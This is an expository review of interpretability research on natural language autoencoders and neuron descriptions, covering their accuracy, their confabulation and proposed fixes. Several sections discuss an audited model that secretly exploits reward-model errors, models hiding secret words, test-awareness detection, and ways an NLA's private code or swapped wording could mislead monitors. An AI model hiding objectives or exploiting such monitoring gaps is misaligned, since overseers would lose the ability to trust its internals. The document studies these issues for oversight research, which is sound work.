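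Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons have the effects that their descriptions suggest. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". The researchers gave selected neurons the activations they have in a sentence about another country, and checked whether the model then named that country's capital. In this task and most others, changing neurons selected by their descriptions had about as much effect as changing randomly selected ones. Changing neurons selected by measuring their activations directly had a much larger effect, so the model did contain relevant neurons, but the descriptions were little help in finding them.

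Part of the problem is that ordinary language is vague. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the words "related to". A reader can't tell whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or just the ingredients of pizza, so two readers might predict different activations. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium.

### Running a layer on descriptions

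*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests how much these errors matter in a working network by replacing part of a layer with predictions made from descriptions. Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The transcoder has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on any one token. It computes which features are active and how strongly, then combines their contributions into the layer's output.

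An automatic pipeline wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. The researchers then replaced the transcoder's first step with another language model, Llama 3 8B. Given a feature's description and a text, Llama rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the feature should be active on the text's last token. Doing this for every feature on 10,000 texts took about 327 million predictions.

Llama predicted strong activations far too often, so the researchers recalibrated its predictions with *quantile normalisation*. This keeps the order of each feature's predictions but changes their values to match the distribution of the feature's real activations. If a feature is actually active on 0.1% of tokens, only the highest 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero.

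The transcoder with its real activations already raised the model's prediction error to that of a version of Pythia trained on a quarter of the data. With every feature predicted from its description, the error matched that of a version trained on 10% to 15%. Setting the MLP's output to zero had a similar effect, so the descriptions recovered almost nothing according to the formula for recovered performance. When the researchers replaced randomly chosen features, the model did worse than with the MLP's output set to zero. Without recalibration, it performed as if it had barely been trained. A sparse autoencoder at the same layer gave similar results.

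The main cause was false positives. *Specificity* is the share of inactive features that the predictor correctly calls inactive. On each token, 32,768 − 32 = 32,736 features should be inactive. With a specificity of 99%, the predictor would wrongly activate about 327 of them, ten times the number that should be active. The actual specificity was around 80%, which implies about 6,500 false activations per token. Even if the predictor found all 32 active features, they would make up only 0.5% of the features it activated. It would need a specificity of 99.9% to reduce the false activations to about 32.

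Tests of single descriptions tend to hide this problem. The pipeline scored each description on 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that do not, so a specificity of 80% means only 20 false positives. But in the network, inactive features outnumber active ones by about 1,000 to 1. Recalibration removes most of the false activations but also sets many correct ones to zero.

The result depends somewhat on the recalibration. An average feature is active on one token in 1,024, or about ten times in 10,000 texts, so the researchers had few examples for calibrating each feature. When they instead matched the predictions to the real activations on the test texts, the rewritten model did better than one with the output deleted. This calibration used information about the correct answers that the descriptions do not contain, but Paulo and Belrose expect a larger sample to have much the same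 effect.

A weak predictor could also make good descriptions look bad. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, had tested this earlier on Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B identified 42% of the active features from their descriptions, and the 70B version identified 44%. Even when the predictor only had to rate the strength of features known to be active, its ratings had a correlation of just 0.1 to 0.2 with their actual strength. Using the larger model therefore made little difference, though both models are much weaker than current ones.

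### A new description for every activation

Paulo and Belrose's pipeline describes each feature once and uses that description for every text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no fixed list of features and instead writes a new description for each activation. Its two parts are the *verbaliser*, which writes the text, and the *reconstructor*, which reads it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together by repeating four steps:

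1. The model under study reads ordinary text, and the researchers take an activation h from one layer, scaled to length 1.
2. The verbaliser receives h in its prompt, in the place of a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs its estimate, ĥ.
4. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small distance.

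Both parts start as copies of the model under study and at first produce nonsense. Before the main training, the researchers therefore train them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of the text. A low reconstruction error doesn't require readable English, so a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of these summaries.

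The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 for that guess and 0.15 for the reconstructor, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Training on the summaries typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

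This formula has the same form as the one for recovered performance, with the average activation as the baseline. But it measures how close the reconstruction is to the original vector, whereas Paulo and Belrose measured how well the model worked with the replacement. An NLA could therefore have a high FVE even if it lost a small part of the vector that strongly affects the model's output.

The two parts might also communicate through a hidden code, such as the order of the sentences. To check, the researchers shuffled the points in a description, paraphrased it or translated it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

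### Editing a description to change the output

An NLA can also turn an edited description into a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other to get Δ, and added it to the model's activation:

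h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the steering strength. When α was high enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers say that steering succeeded about half the time and that some of the new lines made little sense.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem with an edit that did not mention any particular answer. The system prompt showed a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, and the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than a random vector did. However, Opus's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

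Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, propose a weaker interpretation. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers lose points. On this reading, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it represents a belief.

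### Audits without the training data

The main practical test used the model from Anthropic's original blind auditing game, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly exploits errors in reward models. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the published game. The auditor could talk to the model, and in different runs it also had an NLA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a search tool for the training data, or a combination of these. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the model knew its odd habits matched documented errors in reward models.

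Anthropic reported that when the agent had no access to the training data, the NLA raised its success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's response, some of which mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for their common cause.

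NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. They gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, which includes the documents about reward-model errors. Agents did well by searching that data without an NLA, and adding one was almost a distraction. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found in any of these conditions, but when they helped, they helped agents connect a habit with its cause.

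Some choices in the experiment favoured the NLA. The researchers took activations from a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model errors. NLAs trained on a later layer never produced text about reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier rules had undervalued it.

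The verbaliser was a copy of the audited model, so it had learned from the same documents about reward-model errors. When its descriptions mentioned these errors, the information may have come partly from that training and not just from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden objective, but it does matter if a developer treats the description as a reading of what the model was computing at that moment.

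A test on models that hide a secret word suggests that NLAs do not always need such memories. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each model with a secret word and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. But these models are narrowly trained, and much simpler methods can often identify the training topic of such models from activation differences too.

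### Accurate reconstructions from false statements

Many statements in NLA descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about its details, and that statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to identify which individual statements were false.

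Šekrst and Geld argue that this is a basic limitation of the test. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but something can identify an object without describing it truthfully, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing them.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of this point. If a verbaliser consistently swaps the words "reward" and "penalty", and its reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation, every reconstruction will be exactly as good as before, but people who read the descriptions will learn the opposite of the truth. No score based only on reconstruction can detect the swap.

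Experiments show that something similar to the outcome in the proof can happen in practice. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced Claude's initial summaries with implausible ones. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Much of the plausibility of the normal NLA's statements therefore comes from Claude's initial summaries.

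*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual statements in descriptions from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test replaces one detail with a false alternative and checks whether the reconstruction gets noticeably worse. It did so for only about 2% of 1,517 specific statements. The descriptions still gave good reconstructions, and paraphrasing them did little harm, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the general topic.

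The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the reconstructor is not very sensitive to changes in the text. In a related check, it detected a topic that was known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test for details misses a similar share, the true figure would still be only about 7%. Simple classifiers trained on the activations also recovered details much less well than topics. The verbaliser probably filled in many details that were not in the activation.

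Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with the usual training, the two parts developed private codes, in which the reconstructor depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of this wording. Such codes do not explain every failure. Denamganaï replaced the reconstructor of the released Qwen NLA with one from another family of NLAs, and the replacement worked just as well, but the NLA for Gemma 3 12B showed signs of a private code.

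### Choosing between a true account and a close rival

A description with some false statements might still help someone monitor a model, so Denamganaï measured this directly. For about 95 real conversations with each of two models, a language model wrote a short true account and several rivals that differed from it in one or two claims. Another language model then ranked the accounts after reading either the NLA's description or the conversation itself. The measure was

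gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the score with evidence from the wrong conversation. If the floor is 25% and the score is 34%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.75 = 12%.

The gains were 92% to 100% with the conversation, compared with 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the NLA's descriptions. Using an activation oracle instead of the NLA gave 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. The NLA's training explains this pattern fairly well, because it rewards descriptions that identify one activation but never requires them to rule out a similar false account.

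Monitors would not normally need an NLA to find out what a conversation says. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which cannot be determined from the conversation. A simple classifier trained on the activations could often detect this, so the information was available, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Anthropic also relies on NLAs to judge whether a model believes it is being tested, which nobody can tell from the conversation alone. The descriptions suggested this belief on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the measure rose when they steered the model towards thinking about tests and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic.

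These results are good evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the difference need not be a belief. An activation that represents artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond similarly to the same changes.

### When more training makes descriptions less useful

Two studies found that false statements did not become less common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that false statements became more common and the writing got worse as the FVE rose. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, between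 76% and 93% of statements either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. The two studies used different models and ways of judging statements, which may explain why only the second found a rising rate of false statements.

The same descriptions became more useful in other ways. Given descriptions from the released NLAs, a language model could pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Even a false detail can be informative. For example, if a text is about one king and the description names another from the same dynasty, a reader will still guess the subject and the period.

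Usefulness does not always improve with training either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several abilities in 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Some tests cover things the model seems to represent but cannot reliably report, such as when a book was written or the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a strong model would gain less from the NLA.

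Every score improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the results diverged:

- Descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.
- They did not get better at revealing a blogger's age or whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.
- They got worse at revealing when a book was written and at mentioning a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had solved without showing its work.

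The FVE kept rising, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop would have trained too long for some purposes. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description has limited space, and that longer training may replace facts useful to an auditor with others that help the reconstructor more. The lack of progress on hints may have a different cause, since activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. That would fit CHIVE, where NLAs did not help predict the effects of editing a prompt. But Denamganaï's classifier found such information in two other models, so this explanation may not hold generally.

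### Attempts to repair the method

The most direct fix is to reward true statements. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 check descriptions against the text and added its verdict to the verbaliser's reward. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false statements, mainly because they became vague. For example, one text was an announcement of a Korean language event at Cornell. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the extra reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university.

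Adding the reward only for a final 50 rounds worked better. Accuracy rose substantially with only a small increase in vagueness, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added. This reward can correct only statements that someone can check against the text. Nobody knows whether statements about the model's reasoning also become more accurate.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of activations at earlier tokens. The extra layers helped reveal some secret words that are easier to read in early layers, and the summary helped date books. With both changes and the short accuracy reward, the NLA did better than the original on most tests. The changes did not improve results on misleading hints or bloggers' ages.

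Lek and colleagues changed what the reconstructor has to do. In the standard method, the best possible reconstruction depends only on the average of all the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the verbaliser gets no reward for this information.

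In the new method, *Flow-NLA*, the reconstructor sees the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", a description saying that the original activation is horizontal is enough to identify it as "right", so the verbaliser now gets a reward for saying "horizontal". In the table comparing the two methods, classification means answering questions about the source text, such as its topic or language, from the description alone.

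| Model | False or unsupported statements, standard | False or unsupported statements, Flow-NLA | Classification, standard | Classification, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Descriptions also had fewer writing errors, about 0.8 to 1.0 each instead of 1.4 to 1.6. They remained about as useful overall, though somewhat worse for predicting whether Apertus would answer or refuse a request. Despite these clear improvements, most statements still had no support in the text. The new reward also does not require statements to be true, so consistently swapping "reward" and "penalty" would still go unpunished.

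Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for statements that the reconstruction depends on. The score improved, but only because the verbaliser rearranged its sentences in a way that suited the measure. Dingeto therefore proposes changing the model under study. In this method, *RECAP*, developers choose content in advance and train the model so that a simple classifier can always read that content from its activations.

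On the artificial stories, RECAP made nearly all statements about the chosen content true and eliminated the private codes, while barely reducing the model's performance. On Pythia 160M, a new NLA stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, though without RECAP it almost never did. The classifiers were more successful than the descriptions, separating the NLA's true statements from its false ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a model without RECAP. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, the area was 0.95 with RECAP and 0.51 without it.

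A developer could therefore use a classifier to check an NLA's statements without relying on reconstruction. But this requires retraining the model, which nobody has yet tried on a large one. It also covers only content the developer chose beforehand, whereas auditors often use NLAs because they do not yet know what to look for.
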